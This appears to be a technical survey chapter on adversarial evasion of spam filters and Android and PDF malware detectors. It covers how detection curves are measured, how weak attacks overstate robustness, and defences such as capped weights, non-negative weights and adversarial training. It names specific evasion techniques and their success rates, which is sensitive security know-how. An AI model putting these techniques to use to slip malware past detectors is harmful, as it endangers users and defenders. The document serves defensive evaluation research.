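Biggio and colleagues ran an early full sweep on spam filters, using TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam messages. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 emails in chronological order and tested them on the next 10,000. Because the test emails are more recent than the training emails, the results at strength 0 already include the effect of any ordinary change in the mail.

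They trained two types of linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. Both add up word weights but choose those weights differently during training. They trained each type with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They chose the words by information gain, which measures how much the presence or absence of a word helps to tell spam from legitimate mail.

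Biggio and colleagues used the exact method for linear filters to disguise all the spam in the test set, then measured AUC10%. They repeated this with a higher limit on the number of words changed.

The eight filters had nearly equal AUC10% without an attack, but under attack it fell at very different rates, reaching zero after 30 to 50 word changes, depending on the filter. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, so Biggio and colleagues recommend it. This result isn't obvious, because a larger vocabulary also gives the spammer more words to choose from.

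An AUC10% of zero means the filter catches no spam even at a threshold that flags 10% of legitimate mail. Every disguised spam message then scores lower than the most suspicious tenth of the legitimate messages. The strength at which this happens depends on the hardest message to disguise, so the figure of 30 to 50 words is probably higher than the number of changes a typical message needs.

The experiment used a single split of the data, so it does not show how much the curves would vary with other emails. This uncertainty affects close comparisons more than the top result, which was clearly ahead of the other seven. The results are also for simple filters that use only the words in a message, against a spammer with perfect knowledge.

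### Detectors of malicious PDF files

In a 2013 study, Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied a similar sweep to non-linear detectors. They collected 500 malicious PDF files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They split the files at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, did this five times, and averaged the results. The attacker could add between 0 and 50 keywords to each malicious file. They plotted the share of malicious files missed, 1 − D(k), so their curves rise where a detection curve would fall.

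They set the false positive rate at 0.5%, which is little more than one of the roughly 250 legitimate files in each test set. The threshold may therefore have depended on one or two unusual files in each split, which is a good reason to average over several splits.

Between 5 and 10 keyword additions defeated the linear detector, an SVM, no matter how heavily its training penalised errors. A linear detector gives each extra copy of a keyword the same weight, so the attacker does best by repeatedly adding the keyword with the most helpful weight. In most cases this was "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files.

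The researchers capped every keyword count at 100, and the attacker would move to the next-best keyword after reaching the cap. But a file that starts with fewer than 50 copies of the best keyword can't reach the cap with 50 additions, so the attack on such a file only repeats that keyword. A detector that recorded only whether each keyword occurs would at least force the attacker to use several different ones.

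The researchers also tested SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compare a file with examples from the training data, so the effect of adding a keyword depends on the rest of the file. Their detection rate fell more slowly than the linear detector's, but faster than that of the neural networks, where the gradient search often got stuck.

Adding the term that pulls the search towards known legitimate files made the attack on the linear SVM less effective, because the search no longer took the most direct route to a low score. The term helped the attacker significantly against one of the RBF detectors and against the neural networks. The same neural network therefore had two measured curves, one for each search, and the higher one overstated its detection rate. The tester can combine the searches by taking the smaller of the two evasion distances for each file. Scionis and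 colleagues do this with a larger set of attacks, and the resulting curve is never higher than the curve from any single attack.

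## When does a detection curve mislead?

In the PDF experiment, the neural networks looked more robust than they were because the gradient search got stuck. Any detection curve that comes from an imperfect search can overstate robustness in this way, because it shows only what one simulated attack achieved, and a better attack may achieve far more.

### Why the error favours the detector

Let dᵢ be the true evasion distance of malicious sample i, and eᵢ the size of the smallest successful alteration that the simulated attack found. An alteration of size eᵢ works, so the smallest one that works can't be larger:

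dᵢ ≤ eᵢ

If the attack finds nothing, the tester sets eᵢ to infinity and the inequality still holds. The measured detection rate therefore can't be below the true rate at any strength.

Suppose a tester of the six-word spam filter makes the useful changes in alphabetical order instead of ranking them by weight. For message 1, the tester obscures "click" and "free", then inserts "invoice" and "meeting". The score falls from 4 to 3, 1, 0 and −1.5, so the message seems to need four changes when three are enough. Message 4 seems to need three instead of two. The distances for the other messages are correct.

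| Strength k | True detection rate | Rate measured with the alphabetical search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

At strength 2, the tester would report twice the true detection rate. The measured curve still looks normal, since it starts at the correct value, falls steadily and reaches zero.

An attack that breaks the app it alters can instead make the curve too low.

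A mathematical proof that no small alteration works bounds the curve from the other side. With both bounds, the tester knows the true curve lies between them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, prefer proofs where they are available, but note that they often take too much computation even for modest neural networks. A proof also covers only the samples the tester checked.

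### Warning signs

A failed attack and a good defence produce the same high curve. To tell them apart, Carlini and colleagues recommend comparisons in which the tester knows beforehand how a working attack should behave:

- **More strength:** the detection rate should never rise.
- **No limit:** the attack should succeed on every sample, if only by turning it into a sample of the other class.
- **More computing:** doubling the number of search steps shouldn't produce more successes. If it does, the search stopped too early.
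- **More knowledge:** an attack that uses the detector's gradient should beat attacks that use a substitute or random changes.
- **No defence:** the attack should work on a similar detector without the defence.

If random changes succeed on samples where the gradient search fails, the gradient is probably misleading the search. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for this by trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred samples. The number of search steps is harder to fix in advance. On standard image collections, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough for an attacker who knows the classifier, but Carlini and colleagues mention a case that took a million.

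Some detection curves are impossible for any detector. If an attacker can change each pixel by half of its range, any image can become a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Similarly, an attacker who can change any word can turn a spam message into a legitimate email that a spam filter accepts, so the message's evasion distance can't exceed the number of listed words in which the two differ. The changed message would no longer advertise anything, but a search that reports a larger distance has still missed a shorter way to evade the filter.

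A detection curve can also mislead when an attack's changes are lost before the sample reaches the detector, so it helps to count how many remain. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, used an attack called SPSA, which tries random changes to estimate which direction lowers the score. A later step rounded the altered features to values that an app could have. For features that record an app's permissions and similar declarations, rounding removed every change, so the detectors received unaltered apps and the attack's success rate was zero. The paper reports this and bases its main results on another attack.

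A curve can pass such checks and still be wrong. The alphabetical search, for example, passes the first two. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn testers against following it blindly.

### When a plateau is real

The rule that an unlimited attack should always succeed comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel. Malware has features the attacker can't change freely. *PAD* (2023), which proposes a defence for Android malware detectors, lets the attacker add entries to an app's manifest but not remove them. The attacker may then be unable to make a malicious app similar enough to any legitimate one, so the curve can level off above zero.

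The spammer who can only insert words can never get message 1 past the filter, so the plateau at 20% is real. For any linear filter, the tester can check whether a sample can evade detection by making every useful permitted change to it at once. If the filter still catches the sample, no permitted disguise works.

This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, but the tester can lift the restrictions and run the attack again. If the curve still levels off above zero, the search is failing, provided that the detector accepts at least one sample that the attacker could copy. If the curve now reaches zero, the fixed features may explain the earlier plateau, but the search could also have been less effective under the restrictions. An exact method, such as the one for tree ensembles, can confirm that the fixed features are the cause by proving that no permitted alteration evades the detector.

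### An Android defence that seemed to hold

PAD-SMA, the defence in *PAD*, uses two neural networks. One labels apps as malicious or legitimate, and the other checks for signs that an app was altered to avoid detection. Both train on altered malware. At each step of an alteration, three gradient attacks generate candidate changes, and the training procedure keeps the most damaging one.

PAD-SMA had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against each of 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* with an attack designed for yes/no features. In their main test, any app the second network flags counts as malicious, so a disguised app has to get past both networks.

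Gradient attacks have trouble with yes/no features because they take small steps. The search may end with 0.3 of a permission, which the tester has to round to 0 or 1, and rounding can ruin the disguise. The new attack, σ-binary, deals with this in two ways. First, the search tries to lower both networks' scores while keeping down an approximate count of the changed features:

δ₁² / (δ₁² + σ) + δ₂² / (δ₂² + σ) + … + δₙ² / (δₙ² + σ)

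δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a positive constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and approaches 1 when δᵢ² is much larger than σ. Unlike an exact count, this sum has a gradient that the search can use.

Second, the attack rounds the features one at a time, switching each fully on or off in order of its fractional change, largest first. It stops as soon as the app passes.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker full knowledge of both networks and attacked all 3,104 malicious samples in the test set, with up to 10,000 search steps. The attack succeeded on 36.34% of them with at most 10 changed features, on 89.79% with at most 50, and on 94.56% without a limit. The median successful disguise changed 13 of the 10,000 features.

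They also ran older attacks against PAD-SMA, again without a limit on changes:

| Attack | Success rate against PAD-SMA |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 36.82% |
| Mimicry | 67.20% |
| Projected gradient descent, three versions | 69.14% to 79.90% |
| σ-zero | 79.64% |
| σ-binary | 94.56% |

Projected gradient descent belongs to the family of attacks that PAD-SMA was trained on, but it still succeeded on at least 69% of samples when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran it for many steps and tuned its settings to the defence. Running known attacks properly was therefore enough to cause most of the collapse. The comparison with the earlier result isn't exact, because the trained networks differ somewhat. For instance, the undefended network missed 2.13% of unaltered malware here and 1.87% in *PAD*.

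The rounding method alone had a large effect. Against PAD-SMA, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 8.25% of samples with the better of two older rounding methods, and on 36.82% when the features were switched one at a time. Against the undefended network, it succeeded on 49.45% and 100%, respectively. A tester who had first tried the attack with the older rounding on the undefended network would have seen it fail on about half of the samples, and could have concluded that something was wrong with the attack.

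PAD-SMA also produced a flat curve when the attacker didn't know about the second network. Every disguise got past the first network, usually with only a couple of changes, but the second flagged all but 3.32% of them. Allowing more changes made almost no difference because the attack never tried to fool the second network. The curve is a fair measure of detection against this attacker, but not against one who knew about the second network and succeeded on 94.56% of the same malware.

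Even the stronger attack left 5.44% of the samples undisguised. Some of these may be impossible to disguise within the rules, but the attack may have failed to find disguises that exist for others, so the true curve could be lower still.

### Scoring the attack

When no exact method is available, a tester can at least compare an attack with other attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, limiting each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image.

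For every image, they took the smallest successful alteration that any of the attacks had found, and drew a best curve from these distances. They then scored each attack by how close its own curve came to the best one:

score = (D(0) × k₀ − A) / (D(0) × k₀ − B)

D(0) is the classifier's accuracy before the attack, and k₀ is the lowest strength at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to k₀, and B is the area under the best curve over the same range. An attack that never succeeded within this range would have a flat curve with area D(0) × k₀, so it would score 0. An attack that matched the best distance for every image would score 1. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality, and average it over several classifiers to get global optimality.

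For example, suppose the pool for the spam filter contains the alphabetical search and a second search that only inserts words, starting with the most useful.

| Evasion distance found for message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical search | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Insertions only | None found | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best of the two | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| True distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

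The best curve reaches zero at strength 4, so the rectangle has an area of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The areas under the curves are 2.0 for the alphabetical search, 2.2 for the insertion-only search and 1.8 for the best curve. The alphabetical search scores (3.2 − 2.0) / (3.2 − 1.8), or about 86%, and the insertion-only search scores about 71%.

Combining the searches corrects the distance for message 4, because the insertion search found a two-change disguise, but not for message 1, whose three-change disguise neither search found. If the tester adds the exact method to the pool, the best curve drops and reaches zero at strength 3. The alphabetical search's score then falls to 75% and the insertion search's to 50%, although the searches themselves haven't changed. A high score means that an attack does nearly as well as the pool, and the whole pool may be weak.

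In the image tests, no attack scored 100% on average over the classifiers, though the best came close. The same attack could also score high or low depending on who had programmed it. One popular attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in a widely used software library. The library's version started the search from five random points instead of one, and used up its allowance before looking for smaller alterations. In another case, two versions of APGD scored 36.2% and 95.9%, apparently because they measured progress towards a wrong answer differently. One implementation of a different attack failed one of the basic checks above, because it fooled the classifiers on only 38% of images even with no limit on the alteration.

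A tester who happened to choose the weaker version would get a much higher curve for the same classifier. Cinà and colleagues warn in their later paper that certificates of robustness based on such tests may be invalid.

*AttackBench* doesn't cover malware detection, but Cinà and colleagues expect that the method could be adapted to it. This mainly requires a distance for every sample and attack. The tests on PAD-SMA could supply these distances, and taking the smallest one for each app might give a curve slightly below σ-binary's.

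### Curves that cross

Even with good attacks, the order of two detectors can depend on attack strength. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared PAD-SMA with AT-MaxMA, a single network trained on malware altered by a mixture of attacks. Their σ-binary attack had these success rates:

| Features the attacker could change | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 | 23.32% | 36.34% |
| At most 50 | 65.17% | 89.79% |
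| No limit | 96.62% | 94.56% |

AT-MaxMA is clearly better against attackers who can make only a few changes, while PAD-SMA is slightly better when the number of changes is unlimited. Their false positive rates were similar, at 9.61% and 10.43%, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though both rates would be far too high for most uses. The small difference in the last row is less certain than the others because both curves come from an imperfect search, and a better search could lower PAD-SMA's curve by more than AT-MaxMA's.

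In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues looked for the same effect in 30 image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, testing each on 1,000 images. Twenty classified CIFAR-10 images, and ten classified larger photographs from ImageNet. Some of the curves crossed at attack strengths above the one the usual benchmark uses, so the benchmark's ranking was wrong for stronger attacks.

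To see how much this affects rankings, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the classifiers at ten attack strengths. With strength measured as straight-line (ℓ₂) distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. With strength measured as the largest change to any pixel value, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places.

The ranking also depended on how strength was measured. One CIFAR-10 classifier came first when strength was the largest change to any pixel value, the measure used in its training, but between 13th and 16th out of 20 under the other three measures. These rankings use the whole curve, so averaging over strengths doesn't fix this. A malware detector's test carries an equivalent risk if it measures strength only by the number of added features when attackers can also, for example, append large amounts of data.

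A stronger search changed the image results much less than the PAD-SMA results. On the 13 classifiers held back for testing, the researchers' largest combination of attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack at the benchmark's ℓ₂ strength, and by 4.8 points more at most. Image researchers have spent years improving these attacks, and pixels can take many values, so rounding is less of a problem. Attacks on malware detectors have had less scrutiny, so a high curve from a new malware defence deserves more suspicion.

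The image tests count any wrong label as a success, alter images of every class, and have no threshold or false positive rate, so their results don't measure how many malicious samples a detector would miss. The methods still apply if the tester alters only malicious samples, counts only those labelled legitimate, and compares detectors at the same false positive rate. The tester may also need to change the set of attacks. Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients, and say that these don't faithfully test defences with misleading gradients or with parts that have no gradients. Decision trees, for example, have no gradients.

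### Old curves and new malware

A detection curve that is accurate for its test set can mislead a few years later. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, from May 2026, examined this with Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven types of classifier on apps from one year and tested them on apps from later years. They used a substitute classifier to choose the alterations and kept the limits on them fixed.

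Accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training and test years grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy was 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps ran on real phones or in an emulator. A correlation of 1 would mean that the loss grew with every increase in the gap. Accuracy without an attack fell too, so some of this loss was ordinary ageing of the classifiers. But in several cases it fell faster under attack, especially for classifiers that used declared features such as permissions and were trained on the earliest years.

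One possible reason is that newer malware lies closer to the old classifier's boundary, so smaller changes are enough to move it across. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* suggests this explanation but doesn't test it. If it is right, evasion distances shrink before the ordinary detection rate drops much.

Retraining on apps from all earlier years helped with some features but not others. For declared features on real phones, retraining cut the loss of accuracy under attack, relative to a same-year test, from 9.6 percentage points to 1.4. For features that count an app's calls to the operating system, it raised the loss from 16.9 points to 18.7.

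These figures measure accuracy on malware and legitimate apps together, so they aren't detection rates. The study also edited only the feature values and used fixed limits, so it doesn't show how a whole detection curve moves over time. A tester could find out by repeating the sweep on malware from each new year with the same detector and threshold. The tester would also need to remeasure the false positive rate, because legitimate apps change too and the old threshold may no longer flag the same share of them.

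## Can a classifier be built to lose detection more slowly?

Designers can make a detection curve fall more slowly, but the classifier then usually detects less unaltered malware. They have tried limiting how much any one feature affects the score, choosing features that are harder to exploit, making added content useless to the attacker, and training on disguised malware.

### Capping the weights

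In 2017, Demontis and colleagues started from a simple property of linear detectors with yes/no features. Changing a feature moves the score by the absolute value of its weight, so a detector that relies on a few large weights is easy to evade. Suppose an attacker changes k features to turn sample x into x′. Let |w₍₁₎| be the largest absolute weight, |w₍₂₎| the next largest, and so on. Then

(s(x) − s(x′)) / k ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / k ≤ |w₍₁₎|

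The left side is the average fall in score per change. It can't exceed the average of the k largest weights, which in turn can't exceed the largest weight of all. Call that largest weight W. A sample evades detection when its score drops below zero, so the attacker needs

k > s(x) / W

In the six-word spam filter, "free" has the largest weight, so W = 2. Message 1 scores 4, so it needs more than two changes, and its evasion distance is 3. The formula also gives the exact distances of messages 2, 3 and 4, but in general it gives only a minimum, because the attacker may run out of features with large weights.

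Halving W doubles this minimum only if the scores of malicious samples stay the same. Capping the example filter's weights at 1 and changing nothing else leaves all five evasion distances unchanged, because the scores fall too.

To lose detection more slowly, the detector has to reach similar scores by adding up many small weights. Suppose two spam filters each have a bias of −0.5. One gives "free" a weight of 3 and ignores every other word, while the other gives "free", "winner" and "click" a weight of 1 each. A message with all three words scores 2.5 on both. Obscuring "free" gets the message past the first filter, but the spammer has to obscure all three words to get it past the second.

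Demontis and colleagues built the cap into the training of a support vector machine, the type of linear classifier that Drebin uses. They called the result Sec-SVM. Training solves this problem:

minimise ½(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) + C × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)

subject to L ≤ wⱼ ≤ U for every feature j

Here hᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢs(xᵢ)), and yᵢ is 1 if training sample i is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate. The penalty hᵢ is zero only if the sample is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. C sets how much these penalties matter. An ordinary support vector machine minimises the same quantity without the limits L and U. Malware that scores below 1 still incurs a penalty, so training can't meet the limits simply by shrinking every score and has to make more features contribute to the scores.

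The limits on weights could differ between features, allowing larger weights for those that attackers find hard to change. Demontis and colleagues used the same limits for every feature because it is difficult to know which ones are hard to change. They also point out that a detector with capped weights is less compact and harder to interpret than one with few non-zero weights, because it needs many features that partly duplicate each other.

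To choose L, U and C, they looked for the highest value of

A + λS, where S = (D(1) + D(2) + … + D(M)) / M

A is the detection rate without an attack, and S is the average detection rate at attack strengths 1 to M, both measured at a false positive rate of 1%. The rule therefore favors classifiers that detect well across these attack strengths as well as without an attack. The simulated attacker has perfect knowledge and can add and remove features.

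The constant λ sets how much ordinary detection the designer will give up. Demontis and colleagues chose 0.01. Since S lies between 0 and 1, λS can add at most 0.01, so the chosen setting's ordinary detection rate is at most one percentage point below the highest rate among the settings tried. They kept C at 1 and tried nine pairs of limits, with U at 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and L at −0.1, −0.5 or −1.

### Two changes or fifteen

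Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious Android apps and averaged the results over 10 runs. In each run they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them, and gave the other half to the attacker with limited knowledge. The remaining apps formed the test set. They kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features.

Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, the ordinary model's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen were changed. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary model and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

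The experiment also included an average of 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random 80% of the samples and half the features. Averaging spreads the weights too, but less evenly, and the largest weight was about 1. Sec-SVM lost detection more slowly than this model as well.

The averaged model detected more than 96% of unaltered malware at 1% false positives, and the ordinary model and Sec-SVM did slightly worse. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, reported a 95% detection rate for Sec-SVM.

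The cap also affected which features the attacker changed. Against the ordinary model, the best attack mostly added features that are rare in malware, such as unusual permissions. Sec-SVM gave almost all features similar weights, though signs of malware got somewhat larger ones, so the best attack mostly removed features that are common in malware. Removing features is more likely to break an app than adding them, and a count of changes doesn't reflect that difference.

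Sec-SVM also held up against a commercial tool that obscures app code, although the attack in *REPLICANT* later got past it almost every time.

### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often discard most features to make a detector faster. This can leave accuracy on ordinary samples unchanged while making the detector easier to evade, because the remaining features carry larger shares of the score. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, therefore select features by the sum

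G + λS

G is the accuracy without an attack, and S is the average evasion distance of the malicious samples. S equals the sum of the detection rates over all attack strengths, so a larger S means a higher detection curve.

One version of their method starts with no features and adds them one at a time:

1. Add each remaining feature to the current set in turn, and train a detector on each of the resulting sets.
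2. Estimate each detector's accuracy, and attack it to estimate the average evasion distance.
3. Divide the distances by the largest one, so that λ keeps the same meaning as the set grows.
4. Keep the feature that gives the highest sum, and repeat until the set is large enough.

Another version starts with every feature and removes them one at a time. Both are slow. Choosing 100 words out of 500 with the first version means comparing 45,050 sets of words, and training on each set several times for cross-validation. The designer does this before the detector goes into service, so it doesn't slow down mail filtering.

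Zhang and colleagues tried the first version on a linear spam filter and the TREC 2007 emails. They selected between 1 and 499 words from an initial 500. Each of the five runs used 2,500 emails for training and 2,500 for testing. They chose λ so that ordinary detection at 1% false positives fell by at most one point. They then tested sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words against attacks that changed from 0 to 20 words.

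Without an attack, the filters performed about as well as those built by the usual method, and the differences were not statistically significant. Under attack, they detected significantly more spam at every set size, whether or not the spammer knew the filter's weights. But this only delayed evasion, because a spammer who made 20 changes could still evade the filters almost every time, even if they had to train a substitute on 500 emails, provided that they knew which words the filters used.

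The second version gave less certain results on malicious PDF files. Zhang and colleagues used a non-linear detector and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords. The robust selection usually did better, but the results varied so much between runs that few of the differences were significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge. The gains were clearer when the attacker used a substitute detector.

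The method tended to pick keywords that occur more often in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add keywords can't imitate the low counts of a legitimate file, so these features are hard to exploit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that evenly spread weights make a detector hard to evade. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost no correlation between the evenness of the weights and the average evasion distance. They suggest that this is because evenness ignores how the data are distributed. This fits the formula k > s(x) / W, since even weights don't help if most malicious samples score only just above the threshold. The result is a reason not to judge a detector by its weights alone, but it doesn't contradict the Sec-SVM experiment, in which Demontis and colleagues measured detection directly.

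### Making added content useless

Many attacks on detectors only add content, such as ordinary words in a spam message or unused data at the end of a program. Fleshman and colleagues block these attacks by forcing every weight to be zero or positive, so that adding content can't lower the score. The bias has to be negative, or the detector would flag everything, so an input counts as legitimate unless it has enough suspicious features.

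With its negative weights set to zero, the six-word filter catches all five spam messages, including message 5, which contained "click" and "meeting" and used to pass. Inserting words can't get any of them through. But a legitimate email inviting someone to click on a link and join a meeting now goes to the spam folder too.

The designer can do better by training under the constraint from the start, which lets the remaining weights and the bias adjust. For neural networks, Fleshman and colleagues applied the constraint to every layer. They tested it against attackers who knew the whole model but could only add content:

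| Detector | Attack on the ordinary version | Ordinary detection rate | Rate with non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a neural network that reads raw program files | Added data got 95.4% of malware past | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Linear model of six-byte sequences | 41 added sequences got all malware past | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Spam filter, TREC 2006 | 7 added words got all spam past | 99.3% | 82.0% |
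| Spam filter, TREC 2007 | 4 added words got all spam past | 99.9% | 94.0% |

The last two columns give detection rates without an attack. For the linear models, added content does not change the detection rate, by design, so the rates in the last column hold at any attack strength.

The non-negative version of MalConv let through 0.6% of the altered files because of a flaw in its design. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special end-of-file value, and it had learned to treat this value as slightly suspicious, probably because malicious files in the training data tended to be smaller. Adding data, even random data, replaced some of the padding and so made the file look less suspicious. Fleshman and colleagues suggest preventing the padding from affecting the score.

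These losses are much larger than Sec-SVM's, and they go beyond missed malware. On the 2006 emails, the share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 2.6% to 8.8%. Whether the non-negative version is worth using depends on how many attackers add content. When every malicious file carries added data, MalConv's detection falls from 97.2% to about 5%, while the non-negative version's stays near 88%. The two versions raise about the same number of false alarms. By the straight-line formula for coverage, the non-negative version catches more malware once attackers alter more than about 9% of it.

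The constraint does not protect against removals. A spammer can still write "fr3e", and a malware writer can encrypt a whole program to hide its suspicious parts. Fleshman and colleagues accept this but argue that a defence has value if it forces attackers to use more demanding methods.

### Training on disguised malware

Adversarial training works on non-linear detectors too. The designer attacks the detector, adds the disguised samples to the training data with their true labels, retrains, and repeats. In effect, the designer looks for the detector f that minimises the average over the training samples of

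max loss(f(x′), y), over all permitted alterations x′ of x

How slowly a classifier trained on simulated attacks loses detection depends on which alterations the designer permits and how well those attacks search them. PAD-SMA, for example, was trained on three gradient attacks but later failed against an attack that searched better.

Training against an attacker who is allowed to change too much can also harm the detector. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) models training as a game in which the designer chooses a text classifier and the attacker then rewrites messages to evade it. If the attacker can write anything, the best response may be nonsense, and the classifier learns to handle messages that nobody would send.

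They illustrate this with the spam message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". The language model BERT turns each message into a list of 128 numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how alike the messages are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The reworded message "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." gets past a simple classifier and has a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters has a similarity of only 0.735, but an unrestricted attacker would choose it because it evades the classifier by a wider margin.

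Benfield and colleagues therefore require each altered message to keep a minimum similarity to the original. They tried limits of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, training from 100 random starting points for each limit. The loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median performance. Classifiers trained with the 0.999 limit performed much more consistently than those trained against an unrestricted attacker, but only somewhat better on average.

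The results also depended on how many messages the attacker could alter. Allowing ten gave the best results on data from some years and worse results on data from others. These experiments varied what the attacker could do during training, so they don't show how detection falls as attacks on the trained classifier get stronger.

In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) saw a similar effect in Android malware detectors. Their ordinary neural network caught 75.4% of unaltered malware. Some networks caught less than half of it after training against attackers who could change 75 or 100 features, with ten rounds of attack on each batch of training data. The researchers think these heavily altered samples were too unrealistic to learn from. The same settings worked well in another network with a different structure and softened labels, so the designer has to test them on each detector.

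An attack that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. *REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, used adversarial training to harden seven types of Android malware detector. It compared two simulated attacks that copy pieces of code from legitimate apps into malware. APG, a greedy attack, always takes the piece that helps most according to the detector's score. REPLICANT's own attack learns by trial and error which pieces to add.

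Each detector went through 15 rounds of training. In every round, the researchers trained a new attack program against the current detector, collected every successful disguise it found during training, and retrained the detector on them. Successful disguises became rarer as the detectors improved, so the researchers doubled the length of the attack training every five rounds. They then attacked the hardened detectors with full knowledge, using malware that every detector had caught in its original form.

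| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT's attack | Success of the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |

These are averages over the seven detectors. The greedy attack tends to use the same few pieces of code, so detectors trained on it remained vulnerable to other combinations. REPLICANT's attack tries many combinations while it learns, and this variety gave detectors better protection, even against the greedy attack. Protection was weaker than average for HCC, a hardened neural network, against which the greedy attack still succeeded on 51.2% of malware.

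Hardening reduced performance on unaltered apps in the first month after training. The average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious, was 80.4 for the original detectors and 74.8 for those hardened with REPLICANT. Sec-SVM lost the most, falling from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better on average, scoring 29.5 against 26.7, although both scores are poor.

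Adversarial training gave the detectors little protection when attackers could use pieces of code that the training had left out. When the researchers repeated the training with only half of the available pieces, REPLICANT's attack succeeded on 8.7% of malware if limited to the same half and on 91.3% if it could use all of them. An attack that only adds code would in principle fail against a purely non-negative detector whichever pieces it used, but none of the seven detectors was of that kind.

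Routine updates can also undo the hardening. When the researchers retrained hardened detectors every month on 400 new apps, the average success rate of a fixed attack over three years rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including newly disguised malware in each update kept it at 0.6%. That figure is probably too low for an attacker who adapts, since one who could learn from the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time in the earlier test.

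### The 2025 competition

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the data, attacks and false positive rates differ. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues addressed this with the Robust Android Malware Detection competition, held at a machine learning security conference in April 2025. One track measured detection after attacks on the features, another measured it after changes to the apps themselves, and a third measured it as apps changed over time.

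In the feature track, the attacker knew which features the detector used and could query it without limit, seeing its score each time. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test used 5,000 legitimate and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and entries had to keep false positives at or below 1%. The organisers measured detection at 0, 25, 50 and 100 changed features and ranked entries by their detection at 100.

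Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues won this track with DeepTrust. Drebin and Sec-SVM were the baselines. Another entry, C-PCT, was a neural network designed for repeated updates.

| Detector | False positive rate | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
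| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Capping the weights still helped eight years after Demontis and colleagues proposed it. Sec-SVM, which uses this method, caught 15.0% of malware after 25 changes, compared with 0.5% for Drebin, and its detection rate on unmodified malware was only about two points lower. DeepTrust, the winner, did much better than either but still missed four out of five malicious apps at the highest attack strength.

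DeepTrust uses two neural networks, both adversarially trained but with different settings. The more robust network labels an app malicious if its score is at least 0.78. Otherwise the other network scores the app and labels it malicious if the score is at least 0.5. If the score is lower, an additional check determines whether to label the app harmless or return to the more robust network's score, this time with a threshold of 0.5. The attacker sees one score at a time and doesn't know which network produced it. A change that lowers one network's score may have little effect on the other's.

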